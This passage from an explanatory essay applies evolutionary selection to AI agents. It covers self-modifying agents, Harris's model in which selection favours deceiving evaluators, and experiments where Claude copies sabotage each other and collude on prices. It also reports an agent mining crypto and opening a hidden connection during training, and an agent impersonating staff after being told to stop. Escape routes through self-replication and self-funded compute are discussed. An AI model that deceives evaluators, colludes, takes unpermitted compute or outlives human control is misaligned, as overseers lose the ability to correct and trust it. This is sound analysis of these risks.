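| Temporary subagent | Usually its maker's weights, plus instructions for one task | Only further subagents within the same task, if the software allows them | The agent that started it, and the people who wrote the software |
| Copy with its own notes | Weights or access to a model, instructions, and what earlier copies wrote down | Yes, if it can start another copy and pass the notes on | Whoever controls the machine, and the model's provider if the weights are elsewhere |
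| Self-modified agent | Its parent's code with changes, usually around the same model | Yes, if it can still edit code | Whoever sets the rule for keeping agents and pays to run them |
| Newly trained model | Sometimes weights; otherwise data, code or scores that an earlier model produced | Yes, if it helps to train the next model | The developer, at release |

A copy with notes can be very small. According to the Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators*, about 50 kilobytes of text files define an agent built with OpenClaw, a framework that helps a model take actions over long periods. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 540,000 times as much space. Such an agent can move to another machine without moving any weights, as long as it can still reach a model. If a provider cut it off, the files might still work with another company's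 model. The lineage would then keep its instructions and memories but lose any traits that came from the old weights.

### Subagents and body cells

A temporary subagent resembles a skin cell, which dies without passing its mutations to the animal's children, because they develop from egg and sperm cells. A subagent might try to please the agent that started it by reporting that a broken program works. The false report may ruin the task, but if the software then discards everything the subagent wrote, the next task starts from the same weights as before and later agents are unaffected.

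The comparison with skin cells starts to fail, though, because software often keeps what subagents write. Skin cells can't edit sperm, but a developer may train the next model on records of subagents' work, much as OpenAI reused answers that mentioned goblins. An agent may also save a subagent's report in its own notes.

Selection also favors cooperation among body cells for a reason that doesn't apply to subagents. Body cells carry nearly the same genes, and those genes normally reach the next generation only if the whole body reproduces. A subagent may run on a different model from the agent that started it, and even if the model is the same, the number of copies of it hardly depends on whether one task succeeds.

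Cancer is the closest biological match for a subagent that keeps running after its task ends and starts copies of itself. Most tumours die with the animal, but a few spread to others, such as the facial cancer that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other. A subagent that can save files and start programs on other machines wouldn't need such an unusual route to outlive its task. Designers can keep subagents more like body cells by denying them those permissions and deleting their files when the task ends.

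### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In laboratory experiments, agents that modify themselves have already produced long lines of descendants. The best-known example is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses tests instead.

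The system starts with an archive that contains one simple coding agent. This agent has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a feature that might help, and writes it into its code to produce a new agent.
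3. The new agent takes a coding test, beginning with ten tasks that check whether it can edit code at all.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The last step is in effect a fertility test, since an agent that can't edit code can't produce another.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version, the chance is proportional to the score divided by one more than the number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 40 / 4 = 10, while an agent that scores 20% and has none gets 20 / 1 = 20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be the next parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of being chosen, because a mediocre variant sometimes leads to a much better one several generations later.

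Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer models have made those scores unremarkable, but Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with two other versions of the system are still informative. A version in which the original agent made all the modifications did worse, which suggests that the descendants had become better at producing descendants as well as at the tests. A version without the archive, in which each agent built on the most recent one, also did worse.

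The agents could change much less than the name suggests. They gave themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a form of peer review, but they could not change the model's weights, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs and train new models, but left this for later work because of the cost.

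Other systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which people had previously set. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so a change doesn't have to wait for the next generation. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience, so a useful trick can pass between lineages as well as from parent to offspring.

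The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a modest score can therefore produce more descendants if its existing ones do well. This is a sensible way to breed agents, but it makes the outcome harder to predict from current agents' test scores.

### What copies and successors inherit

In tests behind Anthropic's October 2026 warning about household devices, small models that had to set up AI software passed on experience by leaving notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models wrote the notes after failed attempts, with no help from people or stronger models, according to *Anthropic惊人预警* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

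If each copy gets one try at installation, that improvement from a 45% to an 84% success rate would raise a chain's chance of completing five installations in a row from 1.8% to 42%. However, the 84% figure is a high point, so luck may account for part of it. The copies would also still have to complete every other step of replication.

The result shows that copies can inherit something learned, which is the Lamarckian inheritance that Müller and colleagues expect to speed up AI evolution. It doesn't show selection, because the notes could improve every copy equally, and then no variant would gain on any other. Selection would require copies to have different notes, and those with better notes to be copied more often.

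People can at least read the notes, but training data can also carry traits that nobody can see in it, as in the owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and it can affect more than which animal a model names as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student model that began its answers with "Purrfect!" after learning from a teacher model obsessed with cats.

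The effect depends on teacher and student having matching base models. It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also produced it in small open-weight Qwen and Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the results with its models.

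A successor that starts from its predecessor's base model and trains on its predecessor's output meets the main condition, so filtering the data for bad content may fail to remove a bad trait. Starting from a different base model should stop the trait from being passed on this way, but it would cost much more. If LoRA is the cause, training all the weights would also work, but people who make forks often choose LoRA because it is cheap.

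### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Once AI systems design their own successors, humans may still control how many descendants each system gets without controlling what those descendants are like. Harris builds a mathematical model around that split. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m running in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is:

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

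- fₘ is the fitness of program m, meaning the computing that humans give to its descendants.
- Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor.
- Σₘ adds up the contributions from all the programs that might design n.

Humans choose f, but they can't choose Q because it follows from how each program works. Harris also assumes that a design never comes back once its descendants have replaced it, so the possible programs form a tree that keeps branching. Mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has little in common with itself.

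In the long run a lineage's success depends on its lineage exponent:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. The exponent is therefore the factor by which the lineage grows in an average generation over a very long time.

For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's lineage is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten by 512 to 3. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. A developer who compared the two programs' own results would have chosen A, a mistake the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scoring method tries to avoid.

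#### Why fitness need not rise

A population of self-improving programs can become less fit even when selection favors its fitter members. A theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher guarantees that if offspring are exact copies, mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so with exact copying the next generation's mean is 2.5. But if every program designs successors that are 30% less fit than itself, the mean falls to 1.75.

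In the extreme case, each program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Selection then has no alternatives to act on, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris admits that it would be odd for an AI to keep designing worse successors, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a better design.

Mean fitness approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach if fitness has a ceiling and the programs meet a condition Harris calls η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only more locked copies.

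Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 can design only successors with a fitness of 1, whose own successors also have a fitness of 1. Without locking, mean fitness drops to 1 and stays there. If every program instead makes 10% of its descendants locked copies of itself, one unit of the original program leaves 0.2 units of locked copies with a fitness of 2 and 1.8 units of successors with a fitness of 1. The successors' line stays at 1.8 units, while the locked copies of the original double every generation. These copies make up 10% of the population after one generation, 64% after five and 98% after ten. Mean fitness falls to 1.1 at first, then climbs back towards 2.

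A laboratory could do something like this by keeping old versions unchanged and continuing to allocate computing power to them based on their results. But a high average wouldn't rule out disaster if a single bad program could cause one. Without a ceiling on fitness, even the high average is less reassuring, because a very successful new program can outgrow all the unchanged versions while many of its own successors are useless.

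#### Why selection can favour deception

Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, the total approaches its maximum. Both parts must then approach their own maximums, so the population ends up as capable as possible and with whatever level of deception most increases fitness.

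As a made-up example, suppose capability can add up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.5. An honest program at the limit of capability has a fitness of 1.5, and an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 2. If both copy themselves faithfully, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows by a third each generation. A deceptive variant that starts as one program in 1,000 makes up half the population after about 24 generations, even though humans allocated the computing for every copy.

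Harris suggests basing programs' reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, so that they gain nothing by fooling a human evaluator. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, as a descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did, so people also have to detect cheating.

The result also depends on deception adding to fitness. If developers catch deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing, deception lowers fitness and selection works against it. Boudry expects this to happen. The model can't show whether it would, because it takes deception's effect on fitness as given.

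Harris calls the model extremely simplified. The programs don't communicate, form alliances or respond to what humans and other programs do, so none of them can behave differently when it detects a test. In the model, capability and deception evolve independently, although a more capable AI might well be better at deceiving people. Lineages can't merge or reuse each other's code, so the model excludes systems like the one in *Group-Evolving Agents*. The theorems describe what happens after indefinitely many generations, but a laboratory may have to decide after only a few.

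### When copies of one model work against each other

Alliances among copies of one model would make human control harder, but the experiment in which Claude agents released self-copying programs against one another suggests that copies won't necessarily form them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment. In each run, three copies of the same model had to convert one shared program, each into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran this 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

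Sabotage occurred with every model. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended with one copy shutting the others out by force or didn't end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some, one copy had first locked the others out and later let them back in. More capable copies weren't reliably more cooperative, and they could take forceful action sooner.

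Identical weights therefore don't guarantee shared interests, because the copies pursued the incompatible goals in their instructions. The experiment covers one kind of task and one company's models, and the researchers built the conflict into it, so it can't show how often copies would clash in ordinary work. Anthropic did base it on behaviour it had seen in real use.

Some truces also departed from what the users had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assigned task. In a separate pricing experiment, copies cooperated in a way that would hurt customers. Each had to maximise its own profit, but when they had a private channel they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to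 the penny on a public board.

So copies can fight or collude depending on their instructions and incentives, and a developer who has one copy supervise another can't assume they will do either. Copies also tend to act alike whether or not they are cooperating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a project.

The differences that selection could act on among copies this similar would be mostly in their instructions and notes, which agents can already write for one another.

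## Agents that earn money and buy their own compute

Even a copy with good notes can't run unless someone pays for its chips. So far a person or a company has nearly always paid, so humans can end a lineage simply by stopping payment. They would lose that control over an agent that earned enough to pay for its own compute. The agent would sell a service, use the income to keep itself running, and spend whatever was left on another copy that no developer had chosen.

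Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path to such an agent into four levels:

1. A person supplies the accounts and the compute, and can stop the agent by closing them.
2. The agent's income covers its costs, but it still depends on one host, who can shut it down however much money it has.
3. The agent rents new machines and moves its keys, instructions and memory onto them.
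4. The agent also rewrites its own strategy and code when markets or platforms change.

They think the fourth level is a near-term possibility, but accept that no agent has reached it.

### Wallets, payments and rented chips

Most of the technology agents need to make payments already exists. An agent has no legal identity to show a bank, but it can spend money from a cryptocurrency wallet with only the secret key. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes programmable wallets that let an agent bundle several payments into one transaction. Two new standards, x402 and Google's AP2, cover payments that software starts by itself.

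There are also sellers an agent could buy compute from. Qu and colleagues point out that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, accepts cryptocurrency, as do some cloud companies. *The Agent Economy* mentions decentralised networks that rent out GPU time. Identity checks at the large cloud providers remain a barrier, but an agent can look for a seller without them. If it runs an open-weight model on the rented chips, no model developer can cut off its access to the model.

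### What agents have earned so far

The evidence that agents can earn enough is much thinner. The best-known experiments began with *Project Vend*, Anthropic's partnership with the AI safety company Andon Labs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. In a second phase, the shopkeeping agent got an AI boss called Seymour Cash and software for tracking customers. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80%. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic says loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

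Those customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff. When the agent ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, one journalist showed it a PDF as supposed proof that its business existed to spread joy among the newspaper's employees. According to Blockworks, the staff also persuaded it to order a live fish, and profits collapsed.

Andon Labs then tried real shops. In April 2026 it gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Luna missed that forecast. By September its balance had fallen to $60,000 and its revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna would therefore have lost money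 even if it had paid nothing for rent, stock or staff.

The company's Stockholm café, managed by a Gemini-based agent called Mona, has done little better. About a month after opening, it had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though Daily Sabah notes that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. PYMNTS later ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, but in November Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

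Shops are a harsh test, since an agent that works online doesn't need premises or shop staff. But the online evidence is also weak. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which a leading agent succeeded 2.5% of the time, though today's models would probably do much better. They also cite a LinkedIn post whose author says an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. Running a cheap model all day at $1 an hour would use up $24 of that, before any other expenses, and the agent might earn less the next week.

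One agent has published its own accounts. The blog samiopenlife, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reports a single paid job, building a bot for an early client. The cost figures are doubtful because a post on day 58 put total spending at $870, and reaching $2,370 three weeks later would have taken $71 a day, over twice the higher of the two daily budgets the blog gives. Each total is just one of those budgets multiplied by the number of days. The income is easier to believe, since both posts give the same $50 and anyone inventing a figure to impress people would have chosen a larger one.

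Conway, a project launched in February 2026 by a developer known as Sigil, has the boldest advertising. According to TBPN Digest, its software gives an agent a wallet and lets it buy compute, register domains and edit its own code. In a post quoted by Bankless, Sigil claimed to have built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". The project's page gives a rule for these agents: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." On the same page, Sigil mentions having bought more servers for Conway's cloud, so a human supplies machines for the agents to rent. The rule describes how the software should work and is not evidence that any agent has covered its costs.

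Some agents with their own wallets have become rich on paper. In a 2025 headline, the BBC described Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, as a crypto millionaire. But Qu and colleagues say that most such projects depend for money on meme coins, joke currencies whose price depends on attention. A thousand copies of a famous chatbot would have to share the same attention.

### The reports of an agent that mined cryptocurrency

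Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) reported that an agent had started a "side hustle" during training. The story comes from a few paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team linked to Alibaba about how it built an agent called ROME.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The researchers report that the agent diverted chips to mining and, in one case, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, although neither was part of its tasks.

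A later post on X, attributed to the Alibaba team, gave a milder account, in which a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use had simulated a mining program inside an isolated sandbox to create something suspicious to find. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which places the behaviour outside the intended sandbox and describes repeated violations. Outsiders would need the logs to tell which version is right. In May, Live Science was still repeating the paper's version.

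The paper gives no amount mined and doesn't mention the agent spending anything. Even if the paper is accurate, it would be evidence that an agent can take compute without permission, which matters for safety, but not that an agent can pay for its own compute.

### How fast a self-funding population would grow

An agent survives if its income covers its costs, but it needs a surplus to reproduce. If copies pool their money and spend the whole surplus on new copies, the population grows at the rate

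g = (r − k) / S

- r is the income of one copy per day.
- k is the cost of running it per day, including the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.
- S is the one-time cost of starting a new copy.

Suppose a copy earns $12 a day, costs $10 a day to run, and needs $60 to start another. The growth rate is 2 / 60, or 3.3% a day, and the population doubles in about 21 days.

The doubling time depends on whether copies share a wallet. If each copy has to save up alone, it needs 30 days to afford its first offspring, so the population doubles every 30 days instead of 21. Qu and colleagues also describe a kind of tax, in which copies send part of their surplus to the developer. A tax of half the surplus would lengthen the doubling time with a shared wallet from 21 days to 42. They expect developers to start with shared or taxed wallets because developers make money from both.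 A shared wallet would also be safer, since the developer could stop the whole population from reproducing by emptying it.

Money would limit copying much more than technical skill would. The agents in Palisade's tests needed at most an hour to copy a model, but an agent with these finances would need 30 days to save for each copy. Hosts and defenders could therefore take 20 days to shut down the average copy, and the population would still shrink.

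If agents steal their compute, k is zero. With everything else the same, the growth rate is 12 / 60, or 20% a day, and the population doubles in less than four days. A variant that steals compute could lose many copies to detection and still outgrow one that pays for it.

Honest agents can also go broke through bad luck. Freelance income is irregular, so suppose the daily surplus still averages $2 but has a standard deviation of $20. If an agent has a reserve R, an average surplus m and a standard deviation σ, its chance of ever going broke is approximately e^(−2mR/σ²). An agent with $60 in reserve therefore has about a 55% chance of going broke, even if it never spends anything on copies.

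### Whether competition would stop it

The main objection is economic. If a $60 copy earns a surplus of $2 a day, many people will start their own copies, and the price of the service will fall until the surplus is gone. The operators with the lowest costs will survive, and those are likely to be companies. Suppose a company gets a bulk discount and runs the same agent for $8 a day. Once competition has pushed income down to $9 a day, the company makes a dollar a day on each copy, while the self-funding agent loses a dollar. The company can also borrow to get through a bad month and sign contracts that customers can enforce.

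This is a strong objection. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent only needs to be profitable in a narrow field or some of the time, and that running costs are falling. But costs are falling for companies too. A better answer is that an agent without an owner pays no dividends, so it could survive in a niche too small to interest a human. However, it would earn little there to spend on copying itself, and one bad month could shut it down. Competition will probably keep ownerless agents rare.

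Selection will continue among the agents that remain, whoever owns them. Suppose a careful variant costs $10 a day to run, and a careless one costs $9 because it skips some restraint, such as checking every message for misleading claims. If each earns $12 a day, the careful population grows by 3.3% a day and the careless one by 5%. If the careless variant starts at 1% of the total, it reaches half in about nine months.

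The gap between those growth rates stays the same at any price, because each dollar saved buys the same fraction of a copy. But when margins are thin, the careful variant may not survive. At an income of $12 a day, the careful variant still grows in number while its share of the population falls. At $9.50, it loses 50 cents a day and dies out, while the careless variant still makes 50 cents.

Human owners can produce the same result without meaning to. An owner who runs a hundred agents and shuts down the unprofitable ones each month will remove the careful agents first, and may never learn that the others skipped a check. Owners can choose to pay for restraint, as Andon Labs keeps paying for shops that lose money, but that will be hard in a competitive market unless the law makes their rivals pay too.

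PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the names of Andon Labs employees because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name. Mona has no descendants, so this isn't selection, but a variant that dropped this restraint might well get its permits sooner. Qu and colleagues worry that agents under pressure to earn will drift into spam or fraud if those pay better, and they expect safety training to make this less likely without ruling it out. Customers also pay agents for being useful, which counters this pressure when customers can tell useful work from spam or fraud.

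### Who owns the money and who is liable

The law doesn't treat AI software as an independent actor, so liability usually falls on its developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Andon Labs' shops fit this system easily. The founders signed the lease, Luna spends money through a corporate credit card, and the company formally employs the shop's staff, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). People can therefore seek damages from the company, and the founders can stop Luna's purchases on the card by cancelling it.

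An agent that holds the key to its own wallet is harder to fit into existing law, especially if its developer has disappeared or its copies have changed a lot over the generations. Without legal personality it can't own the money, but it can still spend it. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, like a company's, so that courts could fine them and require insurance. But they warn that people would use this status to avoid liability, so they prefer to let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while anyone who contributes materially to its deployment, or benefits from it, stays liable.

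Whether authorities could freeze an agent's funds depends on where the agent keeps them. A bank can freeze an account, but nobody can switch off a cryptocurrency wallet in the same way, as Qu and colleagues stress. However, Conway's agents use stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, and the companies behind the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens in a particular wallet. An agent could hold bitcoin instead, but swings in its price would make bankruptcy more likely, and the agent would still need somebody to sell it compute.

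Qu and colleagues argue that such controls affect how common self-funding agents are, not whether they exist. That effect matters a lot for selection, because a few scattered agents that can't afford offspring will hardly evolve. They suggest adding costs for fully automated customers. When margins are thin, even small costs would have a big effect. In the first example, a $60 fee for each new account would double S and halve the growth rate.

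But a badly chosen fee could backfire. A charge of $2 a day would use up the careful variant's whole surplus but leave the careless one with $1 a day, so only the careless population would keep growing. A charge of more than $3 would make both lose money. Regulators could instead require a deposit that an agent forfeits if it breaks the rules, which would make carelessness expensive too.

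## How dependence on humans can favour helpful AI, and when it stops doing so

An agent with its own income doesn't need a person to pay its bills, but it may still need people to repair it. The writer Samuel Butler considered whether that kind of dependence would make machines treat people well in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in 1863 by The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He expected machines to end up ruling over people, but thought they would "treat us kindly" because they would need people to feed them, help them reproduce and set them right when they were sick. He added that machines would depend entirely on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own. It is hard to know how seriously he meant any of this, since the letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

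Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao turn Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They find that even when AI needs people, selection favours helpful systems only if people give them something that other systems don't get, and only while AI can't easily do without it.

### Helpful copies and shared failures

A lineage in the model is a large number of copies that share weights and infrastructure. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either puts all its resources into replication or uses some of them to help people, for example by running a public-health service. Lo and Zhao call the first action self-directed and the second aligned. Copies inherit a probability of helping. If that probability is 40%, about 40% of the lineage's copies help in any cycle.

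Now and then a failure hits the whole lineage at once, perhaps because of a flaw in the shared weights or a power shortage. The outcome then depends on five quantities:

- p is the probability of a shared failure in any one cycle.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of a copy's normal resources.
- s is targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore a helpful copy after a failure. They restore a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so 50% means that they choose at random and 100% means that they never make a mistake.
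- h_H is human restoration capacity, the number of descendants a copy leaves after a failure because people restored it.
- h_A is self-restoration capacity, the number it leaves without human help.

Some plants target their help in a similar way. Legumes house bacteria in root nodules and depend on them for nitrogen. *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* describes how the plants can cut off oxygen to nodules whose bacteria provide no nitrogen.

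### Why benefits that everyone shares don't favour helping

Suppose one lineage devotes 5% of its resources to public health and a rival devotes nothing. Healthier people can repair more AI systems, but if they repair both lineages equally, the rival gets the same benefit without contributing. The helpful lineage shrinks by 5% relative to its rival in every normal cycle, so the ratio of its size to the rival's halves in about 14 cycles. It would shrink just as fast relative to its rival even if the service saved millions of lives, or if both lineages would die out without people.

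### Helping as insurance

The result changes if people restore only the copies that helped. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure, while a lineage of only helpful copies survives but grows slowly between failures.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which a lineage does better by mixing two actions than by always taking either one. One action succeeds in 80% of generations and the other in the remaining 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no descendants. A copy that always takes the first action succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time that action fails. A lineage that splits its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions grows fastest in the long run, although each copy succeeds only 68% of the time.

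To apply this to helping, we can assume a failure probability of 0.02 per cycle, a cost of helping of 0.05, perfect targeting and no self-restoration. On average, one cycle in 50 is a failure. The table compares lineages with a self-directed lineage after the 49 normal cycles, assuming that each restored copy leaves one descendant.

| Share of copies that help | Relative size after 49 normal cycles | Relative size after the failure |
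|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 78% | 8% |
| 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 100% | 8% | 8% |

The best share is p / c = 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. At that share the lineage loses 2% of its normal growth (40% of copies each lose 5%) in return for protection against an event with a 2% chance.

When targeting is imperfect or the lineage can restore itself, the share that selection favours is lower:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

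(If the result is negative, the favoured share is zero, and if it is above one, every copy helps. The formula requires targeting that is better than random.) Lo and Zhao name the three terms:

- The hedge, p/c, is the value of helping as insurance. It rises when failures are more common and falls when helping costs more.
- Leakage, (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1), comes from people restoring self-directed copies by mistake. Those copies get the insurance without paying for it.
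- Substitution, (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1), comes from the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human help less valuable.

In the example, the favoured share falls to zero once self-restoration reaches about 41% of human restoration capacity, even if people target perfectly. If the lineage can't restore itself, the share reaches zero when targeting accuracy falls to about 78%. With 90% accuracy and self-restoration at 10% of human capacity, leakage and substitution each reduce the share by about 12 percentage points, together leaving 15.5%.

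An accuracy of 78% may be hard to reach when helpful and unhelpful systems look alike. Models of legumes often assume that the plants can consistently punish even moderately less helpful bacteria, but *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* notes that few researchers have reported such consistent punishment.

People could also reward helpful copies between failures. If people can tell helpful copies from self-directed ones with 90% accuracy, helpful copies get the reward 80 percentage points more often. A reward worth 6.25% of a copy's normal yield would make up for the 5% of yield that a copy loses by helping. Selection would then favour every copy helping, however rare failures were.

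### How the conditions can erode

Partnerships between species are rarely stable by default, and *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) argues against assuming that the one between humans and AI will be. In Lo and Zhao's model, either side can cause it to break down.

An AI lineage can also invest in restoring itself, perhaps by spending resources on backups on other machines. In the example, each unit of resources spent on helping yields 20 descendants after a failure (1 / 0.05). If a unit spent on backups yields more than 20, selection favours moving everything the lineage spends on protection into backups. The lineage still gives up 2% of its normal growth for protection, but people get nothing in return. If self-restoration takes no resources, the share that selection favours spending on helping declines gradually as the ability improves, but if it does take resources,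 that share stays at 40% until backups yield more than helping, then drops to zero.

Bacteria have evolved out of dependence in the laboratory. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (2025), Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues paired two strains of *E. coli* that each needed an amino acid the other made. They then exposed 96 populations to sudden, lethal stress from salt or a toxic chemical. Seventy-eight recovered, but only one strain survived in each, and it had evolved to live without its partner. Dependence had made the bacteria more sensitive to stress, and dependence on humans may not do the same to AI. Still, the experiment suggests that when partners fail together, selection can favour self-sufficiency over cooperation.

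An AI population can also outgrow people's capacity to repair it, even without new technology. Suppose people can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration, and each copy's self-restoration starts at 10% of what people can provide for it. The favoured share in the example is then 30%. When the population doubles, people can do half as much for each copy, and the share falls to 20%. It reaches zero after slightly more than fourfold growth. If AI can't keep growing without human repairs, failures may shrink the population until selection favours helping again. The problem also depends on the kind of repair, because spare chips and engineers' time run out, while one patch to shared weights can fix every copy.

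On the human side, people may stop checking which systems helped, because checking takes effort and the helpful AI that results can benefit even those who don't check. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who target the systems that helped and those who restore systems at random. In the example, selection favours no helping at all unless more than 55% of people target, even if those people never make mistakes. Below that level, one more person who targets spends effort on checking but doesn't change the outcome. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who target always do worse than the rest and eventually disappear. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can sustain itself, but only once enough people do it.

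The model treats targeting as an inherited human trait, which would take many generations to change. I find the argument more convincing for companies, since one that pays to vet AI systems may lose business to one that doesn't. The model also leaves out governments, which often solve such problems by making everybody pay for inspectors.

Nitrogen fertiliser makes clover less dependent on the bacteria it rewards for supplying nitrogen, so fertilised soil offers a partial test of what happens when the rewarding side needs less help. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, studied soil from Michigan plots that had been fertilised with nitrogen for 33 years. Clover's preferred bacteria were about a third as common there as in unfertilised soil. A gene variant linked to poor partners was more than 28 times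 as common in the nodules of plants grown with bacteria from the fertilised soil. Scarcer partners and worse partners each accounted for about half of the plants' loss. This fits the idea that helpfulness declines when hosts have less reason to reward it, but the experiment didn't test whether weaker rewards were the cause.

### When some help isn't enough

Even if selection favours some helping, people can end up worse off. The model assumes that self-directed copies harm people and that AI's influence grows as it becomes more abundant. If that influence can grow without limit and a self-directed copy does half as much harm as a helpful copy does good, at least a third of copies have to help for people to come out ahead. The 40% in the example is enough, but leaves little room for error. Targeting accuracy has to stay above 94%, although 78% is enough for some helping to persist. The limit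 on self-restoration similarly falls from 41% of human capacity to 7%. If a self-directed copy does as much harm as a helpful copy does good, half the copies have to help, which restoration alone can't achieve even with perfect targeting.

In the model, humans can go extinct if AI helps them too little and can outgrow the human population without human repairs. But an AI population that can't restore itself at all never drives people to extinction, because as the number of people falls, they can repair less AI, and further failures shrink the AI population. So Butler was partly right, because dependence can limit the harm machines do even when it doesn't make them kind.

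Chance can decide the cases in between. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with AI that could partly restore itself and human repair capacity that grew with the human population. In 52% of the runs, the helpful share rose high enough within ten human generations to keep people growing. Early failures could help people by slowing AI down while human repair capacity caught up.

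### Penalties that reward appearances

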